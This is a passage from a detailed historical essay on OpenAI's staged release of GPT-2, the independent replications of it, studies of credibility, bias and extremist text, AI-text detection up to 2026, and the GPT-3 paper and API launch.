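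Critics objected that withholding GPT-2 made defence harder, because researchers who wanted to build detectors needed the full model to test them on. Zhang argued more broadly that a technology for deceiving people loses most of its power once everyone knows about it, unlike a weapon, which kills people whatever they believe. In his example, Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, but Photoshop has done little damage because everybody knows what it does. Zhang suggested that if OpenAI was worried about a fast attacker, it should commit to releasing the model on a fixed date in the near future.

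*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, said the comparison with Photoshop underestimated the change, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Samwell, a researcher at a large academic laboratory, told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Also, detectors protect people only if websites run them and readers care about the result.

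These doubts about openness as a defence are reasonable, but they don't excuse how little access OpenAI gave researchers. A group at the University of Washington applied to the partnership programme, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration of one of the smaller unreleased models. The group could not examine the model's weights or change how it chose its words, so it decided to build its own model. Two students at Brown University had a similar experience. By limiting access, OpenAI therefore helped prompt researchers to build the copies that undermined its delayed release.

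### The dispute over publication norms

Some researchers objected to the idea that they should decide what the public could have. Heydan, the most senior researcher at a large industry laboratory, could not think of a case where a model would do more harm than good, reasoning that knowledge is ultimately beneficial. Shevlane answers that a trained model is also a machine, which anyone with the file can use even though its makers can't interpret most of its numbers. Others thought misuse was a matter for governments. Frankie, a researcher in the United States, said that the only solution was to stop the harmful use, and that researchers had no power to do that.

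This is partly true, since a laboratory can't punish a fraudster. But a laboratory that has spent a large sum training a model controls who gets it until it publishes the weights. Robin used this argument to defend withholding. Researchers at the software company Salesforce drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argued that a model's makers should not bear the main responsibility for its effects, because other people could cheaply adapt it after its release.

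In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI hosted a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. They did not agree, but according to a member of the Partnership's staff, one guest who had recently designed a pre-publication review process at a major laboratory left keen to consider adding the check. The Partnership later wrote a list of questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they might regret a publication a year later.

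### Who copied GPT-2, and what it cost

The Washington group, working with the Allen Institute for AI, took about two months to build Grover, which it announced in late May 2019. The researchers trained Grover on news articles, so a user could supply a headline and a web address and get a matching story. They also built detectors for machine-written news. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought keeping such models from researchers was the biggest danger. He still held back the largest version at first because some colleagues considered it risky and he did not want to upset them.

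The restriction on Grover was weak. Zellers sent the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google, and his team published the training code, which OpenAI had withheld for GPT-2. In September the team released the largest model to everyone, reasoning that similar ones were already available. Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, proposed a more formal system in which other researchers would examine the code and a smaller model, and reviewers would then vote on whether to publish the full one. He admitted that key problems with the idea remained unsolved.

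Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the secrecy made the project more attractive to him. He had never used this kind of network, and the work took him roughly 200 hours. OpenAI had released about 80% of the code he needed. In a follow-up post, *Addendum*, he reported that his model performed significantly worse than the original.

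By the next day Leahy was on a call with OpenAI's Jack Clark, who told him more about possible misuse, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards but still meant to publish. Then he spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher thought that releasing the model would do little direct harm, but he argued that laboratories would one day need time to make much more dangerous systems safe, and that researchers should get used to giving one another that time. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model to himself, not wanting to become the famous case of someone who had refused to cooperate.

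The symbolic argument therefore persuaded him more than the danger of GPT-2 did. His case shows that persuasion could work, but he already admired the institute, and OpenAI could not count on reaching every capable student.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown, wrote to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no answer. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI had noted that no model of the largest size was public, they published a model of that size, based on Grover's code. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, said that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had been able to do it, so a great many others could too. The next month Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users specify the style of a text, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

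Salesforce said it had consulted experts at the Partnership on AI before releasing CTRL. But its researchers had worked through the Partnership's questions privately with the company's own ethics team, and they told Shevlane their answers were confidential. The Partnership's staff had not recommended the release.

Shevlane puts the computing cost of a copy of GPT-2 at about $25,000 to $50,000. Leahy valued the computing he used at around $43,000, and the Brown group estimated about $50,000 for one training run. These figures leave out the cost of mistakes. Gokaslan and Cohen used $500,000 worth of computing to train ten models, though the first was the best. But Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train a copy for under $10,000.

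The students did not pay these sums themselves, because Google gave Leahy and the Brown pair free use of its cloud computers. Google, which OpenAI had feared would be the first to publish a similar model, also helped the Grover and CTRL teams. Gokaslan said that Google wanted more published papers that relied on its own chips, and that GPT-2 was good marketing for them. Shevlane adds that programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to particular hardware, so researchers who built on these copies would find it easier to stay with Google's chips than to switch to its rival Nvidia's. According to Gokaslan, the Google team was happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly.

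Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which normally publishes its models, said in May that it would release nothing larger until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it held back its larger model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the risk. Nvidia published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but not its weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad press.

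Shevlane thinks companies find such restraint easier than universities do, because their managers review papers before publication and their lawyers and press officers worry about scandal. Universities rarely have that power over their researchers. The field is also scattered, with about 1,000 papers at one leading conference in 2020 coming from nearly 500 organisations. Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind several of these decisions, so the companies' motives remain uncertain.

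He estimates that because OpenAI did not publish everything in February, a malicious user would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. It is less clear that the delay prevented any harm, since OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse even after releasing a model half the full size. The delay did allow time for research and debate, which was most of what OpenAI had said it wanted.

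### Later uses of staged release

In 2021 OpenAI again used a staged release, for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI had been unsure how people might misuse CLIP and had learned something from the early versions. Outsiders combined CLIP with other models to create pictures from written descriptions, a use OpenAI had given little thought. CLIP is better evidence for staged release than GPT-2 is, because OpenAI learned of the unexpected use while it could still take it into account.

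OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which Robin described as following up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2". Outsiders could now study a full-sized model without receiving a copy, which removed much of the conflict between letting them do research and keeping control of the model. Clark had helped write the GPT-2 announcement. According to Willison (2024), when Clark looked back on it in 2024 he still supported its call for governments to monitor AI, but he urged extreme caution about giving governments more power because nobody would be able to take that power back.

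OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day. It did not stage the release by size, but its researchers had first fine-tuned the larger model to find out how much it could help someone plan a biological or cyber attack. This kind of testing suits open weights better than waiting for signs of misuse, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

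In 2026, Anthropic took an approach somewhat like OpenAI's in 2019 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Unlike OpenAI, which had released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, Anthropic staged access by user and did not release the weights.

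## What the GPT-2 studies measured, 2019

Between the first and last releases of GPT-2, OpenAI and its research partners tried to replace guesses about the model with measurements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) collected the results in August and was expanded in November.

Nine of the fifteen authors worked at OpenAI, and the outside partners were not fully independent. OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to show OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

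### Whether readers believed it

Sarah Kreps, who studies government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain started with a New York Times report about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two and used it to generate the rest. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and asked them how credible they found either the real article or one of GPT-2's versions. They tested three sizes of GPT-2, with about 500 people for each.

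In this first experiment, the researchers generated 20 to 25 articles at a time and showed readers the best few, to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time. Readers judged articles from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. OpenAI reported slightly different numbers in August: 72% of one group found GPT-2's text credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's.

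Even the selected articles were not very good. Kreps, McCain and Brundage published the experiments in full a year later, in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). In the methods appendix, they explained that they had removed articles with obvious mistakes, such as a congressman who chaired a committee that does not exist, and a claim that DPRK, the initials of North Korea's official name, were those of Kim Jong Un's father. But both mistakes also appear in the articles that the appendix lists as shown to readers for the 355-million-parameter model, so the screening was less strict than the appendix suggests.

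In their October 2019 follow-up, Kreps and McCain no longer had people select the articles. OpenAI generated 300 articles with each model, and a program deleted advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people read one article each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

| Model size (parameters) | Average credibility score |
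|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The first experiment had measured what a person could get from GPT-2 by choosing its best output. The follow-up was closer to an automated spam operation, which publishes good and bad articles alike. Readers still rated the articles fairly highly, since a score of 6.91 is equivalent to just under 3 out of 4 on each question. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although more readers gave full marks to an article from the largest (19 out of 200, against 14). Kreps and McCain's report to OpenAI gave no score on this scale for the real article, so the follow-up doesn't show how close the unselected text came to real journalism.

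In their comments, many readers said they could not follow the logic of the article, and one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Another said the article they had read "seemed very well researched". Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that people tended to explain mistakes away, and cared more about whether a story was plausible than whether it was accurate. Few members of the public knew in 2019 that a program could write a news article, so later readers may well have been more suspicious.

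Readers can believe an article without changing their minds about its subject. In another experiment, Kreps and her colleagues used GPT-2 to write versions of immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. They reported that none of the stories changed readers' attitudes to immigration. This is only limited evidence against the stronger fears about machine-written propaganda, because a real campaign would expose people to many messages, and the researchers had not tested messages tailored to particular ethnic or racial groups.

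### Extremist text

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism asked whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to its own ideology. The researchers fine-tuned four copies of the model, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. They compared the most distinctive words in each copy's output and used an algorithm to sort the texts by topic.

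Each copy soon began using the vocabulary of its sources, and the generated texts fell into fairly clear ideological groups. In one lapse, the white supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual themes. This was apparently because one of its sources included opposing arguments in order to rebut them.

This was good evidence that someone could produce ideological text in bulk without writing each piece, but it did not show that the text would recruit anybody. Word counts and topic groups only measure how similar texts are. The centre still planned to ask experts and ordinary readers whether they could tell the output from real extremist writing.

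The researchers also tried the detector from the University of Washington's Grover project. It missed most of the text from the fine-tuned copies, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers argued that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator would have reason to suspect a language model. The argument is sound for a network with thousands of posts, as long as false alarms are much rarer than 1%, but it doesn't help an investigator judge a single post.

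### Bias probes

OpenAI's staff tested the two largest GPT-2 models for prejudice by giving them the opening of a sentence, collecting at least 100 continuations and sorting them into categories. GPT-2 usually made "the criminal" a man. It made "the victim" a man slightly more often than a woman, but male victims tended to be shot or beaten, and female victims to suffer sexual or domestic violence. It most often described police suspects as white or black, and it strongly associated God with Christianity. When staff typed a sentence in Bangla, it mostly replied in English or a mixture of languages, and the Bangla it wrote was largely gibberish.

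Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that some of these patterns resemble American statistics. For instance, men made up 73% of arrests in 2017. They also noted that black people accounted for 27% of arrests but only 13% of the population, and that a model can reinforce prejudice as well as reflect it. A pattern with a basis in official figures could still do harm in a product, such as one that summarises job applications.

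The larger model was twice the size of the smaller one, but the two showed no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias. The larger one handled Bangla a little better. The tests were small, each covered only a few wordings, and no standard method existed for measuring bias in such a model. The University of Oregon was still developing a broader set of tests.

OpenAI published the results with the model in a model card, a document that describes a system's limits and suitable uses. It therefore knew about these biases when it released GPT-2, and it responded by warning users about them.

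### Monitoring people who might misuse GPT-2

OpenAI sorted potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, who might have a political motive or just be curious. As an example, Solaiman and colleagues cited the users who had turned Microsoft's Tay abusive. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build a malicious tool, such as a spam generator. The top tier was *advanced persistent threats*, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, that pursue a target over a long period.

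OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage in February. It had declined by mid-May. Those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. A few announced explicit plans, but staff found no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. Programmers had also built tools for running GPT-2 on Reddit and Discord, a chat service. The tools had innocent uses, but they worried OpenAI because malicious groups organised on the same sites.

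Such monitoring works only on people who discuss their plans in public. A government agency or a professional criminal gang can employ its own programmers, so it has no reason to ask strangers for help. If the text it generates is convincing, its posts look like anyone else's. OpenAI thought this top tier of actors had the most means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them and that governments and specialist companies were better placed to do so. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, though it did not name the governments or say what the experiments were for.

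The lack of observed misuse was therefore reasonable evidence that amateurs were not misusing GPT-2, but very weak evidence about states. It also depended on how awkward the model was to use, since getting consistently convincing messages out of it still took a lot of human supervision. Solaiman and colleagues expected this difficulty to encourage someone to build a public service for producing text at scale, which would let unskilled people misuse the technology. They called that "a substantial threat" but could not say when it would arrive. OpenAI itself opened such a service to approved users the next year.

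### Detecting GPT-2's text

OpenAI's simplest detector classified passages by how often words and pairs of words occurred in them. OpenAI tested it on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would have been right half the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes its writing less varied, the detector was right 97% of the time for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

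Researchers built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model better suited to analysing text than writing it. The detector was about 95% accurate at identifying the largest model's output, but its performance depended heavily on the text it was trained on. A version trained only on text from the 40-word setting was right about 99% of the time on similar text, but no better than chance when GPT-2 could choose from its whole vocabulary. Training on more varied text largely solved that problem. Accuracy passed 90% only when passages reached about 70 words. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector, and accuracy dropped to 76%.

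OpenAI did not consider 95% enough for a detector to be used alone. In August it had said that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A school shows why. Suppose it collects 1,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 50, and checks them with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text. The detector flags 95% of the 50 machine-written essays, which is 47.5. It also flags 5% of the 950 honest ones, which is again 47.5. The chance that a flagged essay is machine-written is therefore:

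0.95 × 50 ÷ (0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 950) = 0.5

A flagged essay is as likely to be a student's own work as a machine's. If a machine had written half of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag 475 correctly and only 25 wrongly. A test on equal numbers of human and machine-written essays therefore makes a detector look more useful than it would be in most classrooms. With 99.9% accuracy and the original 50 machine-written essays, the detector would catch nearly all 50 and wrongly flag about one honest student.

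Solaiman and colleagues recommended combining detectors with human judgement and *metadata*, meaning information about a text other than its words, such as how long someone took to write it. They expected more organisations to need metadata, and mentioned the education system in brackets as an example. This brief mention shows that people at OpenAI had thought about undisclosed machine writing in education by November 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

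### Detection after GPT-2

OpenAI had no reliable detector ready when ChatGPT came out. It published a new detector two months later, on 31 January 2023. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool correctly flagged 26% of machine-written passages in a test on English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, it would have caught 13 of the 50 machine-written essays among the school's 1,000 and wrongly flagged about 86 that students had written themselves. OpenAI warned people not to use it as their main evidence, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

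OpenAI considered its newer detector, though poor, significantly more reliable than its previous one on text from recent models. Detectors trained on GPT-2 no longer worked well. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested an open-source detector of this kind, also based on RoBERTa, on passages that people had written before 2020. It wrongly flagged 31% of the Amazon reviews and 78% of the news articles as AI-generated.

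Commercial detectors did far better in the same test. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged at most 1% of human passages in any category and missed at most 2% of the machine-written ones. Jabarian and Imas had adjusted each detector's threshold to suit their test texts, which made all of the detectors look better, but later results were similar. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19.

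By December 2026 general-purpose models could also detect machine-written text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram. At those rates the school would catch 48 or 49 of the 50 machine-written essays and probably accuse nobody unfairly.

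People have not become nearly as good as software at recognizing AI-written text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked university admissions staff to rate how likely each essay in a set was to be AI-written. If GPTZero's verdicts are taken as correct, the staff's ratings would have ranked an AI-written essay above a human-written one about 70% of the time. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions rounds before ChatGPT.

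OpenAI predicted in 2019 that detection would get harder as models grew, but this was wrong for plain, unedited text, at least by 2026. Its warning that people would adapt their text to evade detectors has held up better. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author, three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations, and a larger share of those in scientific writing.

AI detectors can flag human writing that AI has polished and miss AI writing that has been disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases using the abstracts of published papers. After an AI model polished the abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 80% of them, depending on the detector and the age of the paper, though neither had flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. When AI rewrites, including completely new abstracts,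 were run through software designed to disguise machine writing, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. A student who openly used AI to tidy up an essay could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write the whole thing and then disguised it. However, the polishing went beyond correcting grammar, and the result may not apply to every disguising program, since Pangram largely withstood a different one in Jabarian and Imas's test.

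Another approach is *watermarking*, in which the developer builds a hidden statistical pattern into a model's choice of words. It could be much more accurate, but OpenAI has not released such a tool for text. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), OpenAI says it is wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers. In a 2024 survey, two-thirds of American teachers said they regularly used detectors. Karr and colleagues advise teachers to look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation before punishing anyone, which is close to what OpenAI recommended in 2019.

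## GPT-3: published warnings and the decision to sell access, 2020

OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in a paper on 28 May 2020 and invited companies to apply for access two weeks later. The paper included a section on the harm the model might do. OpenAI's staff also worried, but did not say in that section, that GPT-3 might encourage other laboratories to build much more powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe.

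### What GPT-3 could do that GPT-2 could not

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text instead of 40. The main gain was in *few-shot learning*, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In one illustration in the paper, the user types an instruction to translate English into French, gives "sea otter" with its French equivalent, and then types "cheese". The model should continue with "fromage". GPT-2 had shown traces of this ability, but on some tasks people had to fine-tune it before it did anything interesting.

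GPT-3's results varied widely. In OpenAI's tests it added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, though nobody had programmed it to do arithmetic. It answered 83% of a set of common-sense questions about the physical world correctly, more than any earlier model. Its reading comprehension scores ranged from 36% to 85%, depending on the test, and were generally lower than those of models fine-tuned for the task. Stanford HAI's *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* reports that early users also got it to write computer code and to make charts and websites from a description.

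For misuse, the simpler way of giving GPT-3 a task mattered as much as its better prose. A fraudster needed a collection of examples, some computing power and some programming skill to adapt GPT-2, but could simply describe the job to GPT-3 after getting access.

### The risks described in the paper

Tom Brown and 30 co-authors at OpenAI tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from ones written by people. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website Newser and had models of several sizes write a roughly 200-word article for each. A program selected the articles so that nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. To check that readers were paying attention, the researchers also had them judge articles from a deliberately bad model.

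| Model that wrote the articles (parameters) | Readers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model (160 million) | 86% |
| 125 million | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (full GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers could hardly tell the full model's articles from real ones, judging correctly only 52% of the time. They did no better in a further test with articles of about 500 words. Accuracy also depended on the story. Readers were right only 12% of the time about GPT-3's article on a split in the United Methodist Church, compared with 61% for one about an actor's dinner jacket.

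OpenAI's test was harder for the model than Cornell's experiments with GPT-2, because OpenAI's readers knew they were looking for machine-written articles. But it did not measure whether anyone would believe the articles or act on them, and some of the articles contained factual errors that a reader could have checked.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists several kinds of misuse: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, in which someone invents a situation to trick a person into giving up information. It argues that better machine writing would make all of these easier, because each depends on people who can write well enough. The paper mentions fraudulent essays only in this list. It spends several pages on news articles but does not test how good an essay GPT-3 could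 write or estimate how many students might submit one.

In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI judged that the danger from amateurs and moderately skilled programmers was "not immediate", because its monitoring of forums had found few experiments and no successful misuse. It also asked professional threat analysts about governments and other well-funded groups. The analysts had noticed no change in the operations that might have benefited from a language model, and they doubted that such groups would invest much in the technology while it was so hard to control what a model wrote.

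The researchers gave the example of a propaganda bot that writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense the other 1%. The bot saves its operator a lot of labour, but a person still has to check every post, which limits the size of the campaign. They expected AI researchers to eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users. OpenAI itself helped to make this forecast come true when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. But most of the evidence for the reassuring part of the assessment came from experience with GPT-2, a much weaker model.

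The researchers measured gender bias by giving GPT-3 openings such as "The banker was a" and comparing the probabilities of male and female words. A male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. Male words were much more likely for legislators, bankers and sheriffs, and female words for midwives, nurses and housekeepers. Adding "competent" before the occupation increased the average bias towards male words.

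To test for racial bias, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-3 and its smaller versions describe people of different races, then scored the words as positive or negative. Descriptions of black people had the lowest score in five of the seven models, and the gap between groups narrowed only slightly in the larger models. The researchers warned that the scores partly reflect the subject of the text, since a discussion of slavery will contain many negative words. GPT-3 also used "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" more often with Islam than with other religions. These tests were more systematic than OpenAI's tests on GPT-2, but they measured the model's associations, not how a product treated real people.

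The section on energy was short. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for the largest GPT-2. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a whole day. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argued that a trained model was surprisingly efficient, since it could write 100 pages with about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity. But total energy use grows as more people use the model. By March 2021, GPT-3 was writing 4.5 billion words a day. At 500 words a page, that would have taken about 36,000 kilowatt-hours a day if the full model had written them all.

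"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" treated false text mainly as something people would produce on purpose. It said much less about honest users who might believe a wrong answer, and it did not analyse the effect on jobs.

### A dull paper, and a research tool that became a product

Cameron, the senior employee who had tried GPT-2 on fake news in an airport, told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that OpenAI delayed the paper because of "AGI stuff". He didn't elaborate, but people who feared AGI often argued that AI's abilities were improving faster than methods for keeping it safe, and that a paper showing how much a model gained from size alone would widen the gap.

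The delay lasted months, and Cameron conceded that "it doesn't really count". He described the wait as nerve-racking because another laboratory could have published first. OpenAI also tried to avoid attention by releasing what he called "just a really big, dull paper". The researchers filled it with graphs and analysis from several disciplines, discussed the model's weaknesses, and did not prominently feature examples of its writing. OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a story about unicorns and briefings for journalists, but it published no blog post about the GPT-3 paper, which the researchers announced on Twitter.

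OpenAI risked losing credit for the discovery by waiting, so the delay is fairly good evidence that its concern was sincere. The delay also suited the company by keeping a valuable method from competitors for a few months. Either way, it was a precaution against a race to AGI, and there is no sign that OpenAI used the time to prepare for disinformation or cheating.

Connor Leahy, who had once decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, thought the precaution had failed completely. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had considered it silly to keep making models bigger, and that this belief had usefully slowed the field. He said OpenAI had destroyed that belief, and called this "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". If he was right that GPT-3 changed researchers' minds, the paper's tone could not have helped much, because specialists could see from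 the graphs that larger models did better.

In about January 2020, some OpenAI researchers proposed the API as a way for colleagues to use GPT-3, because they had noticed that they discovered more about a large model when more people played with it. Cameron doubted that it had started as a commercial project, but people soon saw that it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI also had an agreement with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019. "We have a slight incentive to try and make some money," Cameron said, adding that showing OpenAI could do so was good for the relationship with Microsoft.

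Microsoft was by then paying for computing hardware as well as salaries. In May 2020 it announced a supercomputer, one of the five most powerful in the world, built "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* on the day of the launch. TechTalks took it as a sign that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company.

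### The API as a safeguard and as a business

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) began by noting that the company had withheld its text generator in 2019 for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models: sales would pay for research, safety and policy work; small businesses could not afford to run such large models themselves; and OpenAI could respond to misuse.

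OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3, starting with a private trial for customers it had approved. Before a customer could launch an application, OpenAI reviewed who would use it, how risky it was and how freely people could generate text with it. The company thought applications were especially open to misuse if they let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject. It said it would cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or *astroturfing*, which means faking grassroots support. It also said it could not foresee every consequence, and gave this as a reason to start small. How well the rules worked in practice is a separate question, but OpenAI kept the power to change them.

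Shevlane points out that these controls work only while nobody offers an equivalent model without them. OpenAI relied on what he calls a "compute moat", meaning that training GPT-3 cost so much that few others could do it. Cameron thought the moat was "tiny" and would last "a year, at best". Robin, from the policy team, worried that an open version would weaken OpenAI's rules, especially among the least ethical users.

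Leahy was trying to build that open version with EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers in which he was now a leading member. He had come to believe that independent researchers needed to study GPT-3 closely because its successors might be dangerous. Google lent the group computers, as it had for the copies of GPT-2, but could not spare enough for a model of this size. By December 2020 the volunteers were close to giving up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company, offered to buy the hardware if they would test it, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed delivery. In February 2022 the volunteers released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. BigScience published a model of GPT-3's size in July 2022, so GPT-3 had gone about two years without a free counterpart of its size, twice as long as Cameron's best case.

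OpenAI weakened its own argument somewhat in September 2020, when it announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services as part of their partnership (OpenAI, 2020). In the announcement, OpenAI assured API customers that nothing would change for them, but did not mention any review of what Microsoft built.

The other objection to the API was that it advertised GPT-3. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets mentioning the model between 12 and 22 July 2020. Nearly two months after the paper came out, the number of tweets rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. In the most popular ones, early users showed that GPT-3 could write working code. The publicity needed to sell GPT-3 undid the earlier effort to keep the paper dull.

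It is less clear how far the API sped up competition. Cohere and AI21 Labs soon sold access to similar models, and OpenAI had shown them that there might be a business in it. Huawei, DeepMind and others built large models for research, but their engineers could have learned from the paper alone that larger models were worth the expense. The publicity probably affected investors and executives more than specialists, though Shevlane's figures measure only attention.

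Going first had some benefit, since Cohere and AI21 adopted usage rules very like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that the company's name in AI21's terms of use often linked to the OpenAI Charter, apparently because the drafters had worked from OpenAI's documents. Robin told him that OpenAI had published its rules partly to influence how others governed language models. Releasing the model freely would have given competitors no such rules to copy. On balance, the API was a better safeguard than publishing the weights, and it also brought in money.

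### The workshop of October 2020

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. They included computer scientists, linguists, philosophers, political scientists and specialists in communications and cyber policy. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. The published account, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, therefore attributes opinions only to "one participant" or "several participants". It is good evidence that participants raised these ideas, but it does not show which ideas OpenAI's own staff held.

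Several participants expected models to keep improving as they grew. One said the trend felt like "a law of physics or thermodynamics". Participants disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood anything. Some thought understanding required intentions or the ability to act on requests in the real world. Others thought the question mattered less than people supposed, since humans do many things they understand poorly. They gave the example of a man who won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French.

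The main dispute over disinformation was about cost. A sceptic drew the same comparison with Photoshop that Hugh Zhang had drawn over GPT-2, and added that it might still be cheaper to hire people to write propaganda. Others thought a model would be far cheaper than training and paying writers. Both sides agreed that somebody should measure the costs. Cost was a more useful question than whether GPT-3 could write a convincing article, because a propagandist with cheap writers gains little from a machine that writes equally well. One participant also suggested that platforms might have to stop judging posts by their wording and rely on metadata, as OpenAI had proposed in 2019.

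On bias, the group disagreed about who should decide what counts as harmful. One participant compared the problem to moderating social media, where companies disagree about a lot but all remove child abuse images and serious threats. Another suggested starting from the groups that discrimination law protects. Some said that a company like OpenAI had no standing to make these choices for society. Technical remedies raised the same difficulty, since someone has to choose the people who rate a model's answers to improve it, and a filter that blocks slurs can also silence the minorities who have reclaimed them.

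The participants discussed work more directly than the GPT-3 paper had. They noted that some jobs involving text are enjoyable, such as creative writing, while others can be traumatic, such as content moderation. One warned that leaving companies to decide which jobs to automate would probably have bad results. The group gave no numbers or dates, and its remarks on education were equally general. Someone also suggested that OpenAI could give API access to people in many parts of society and watch for early signs of change.

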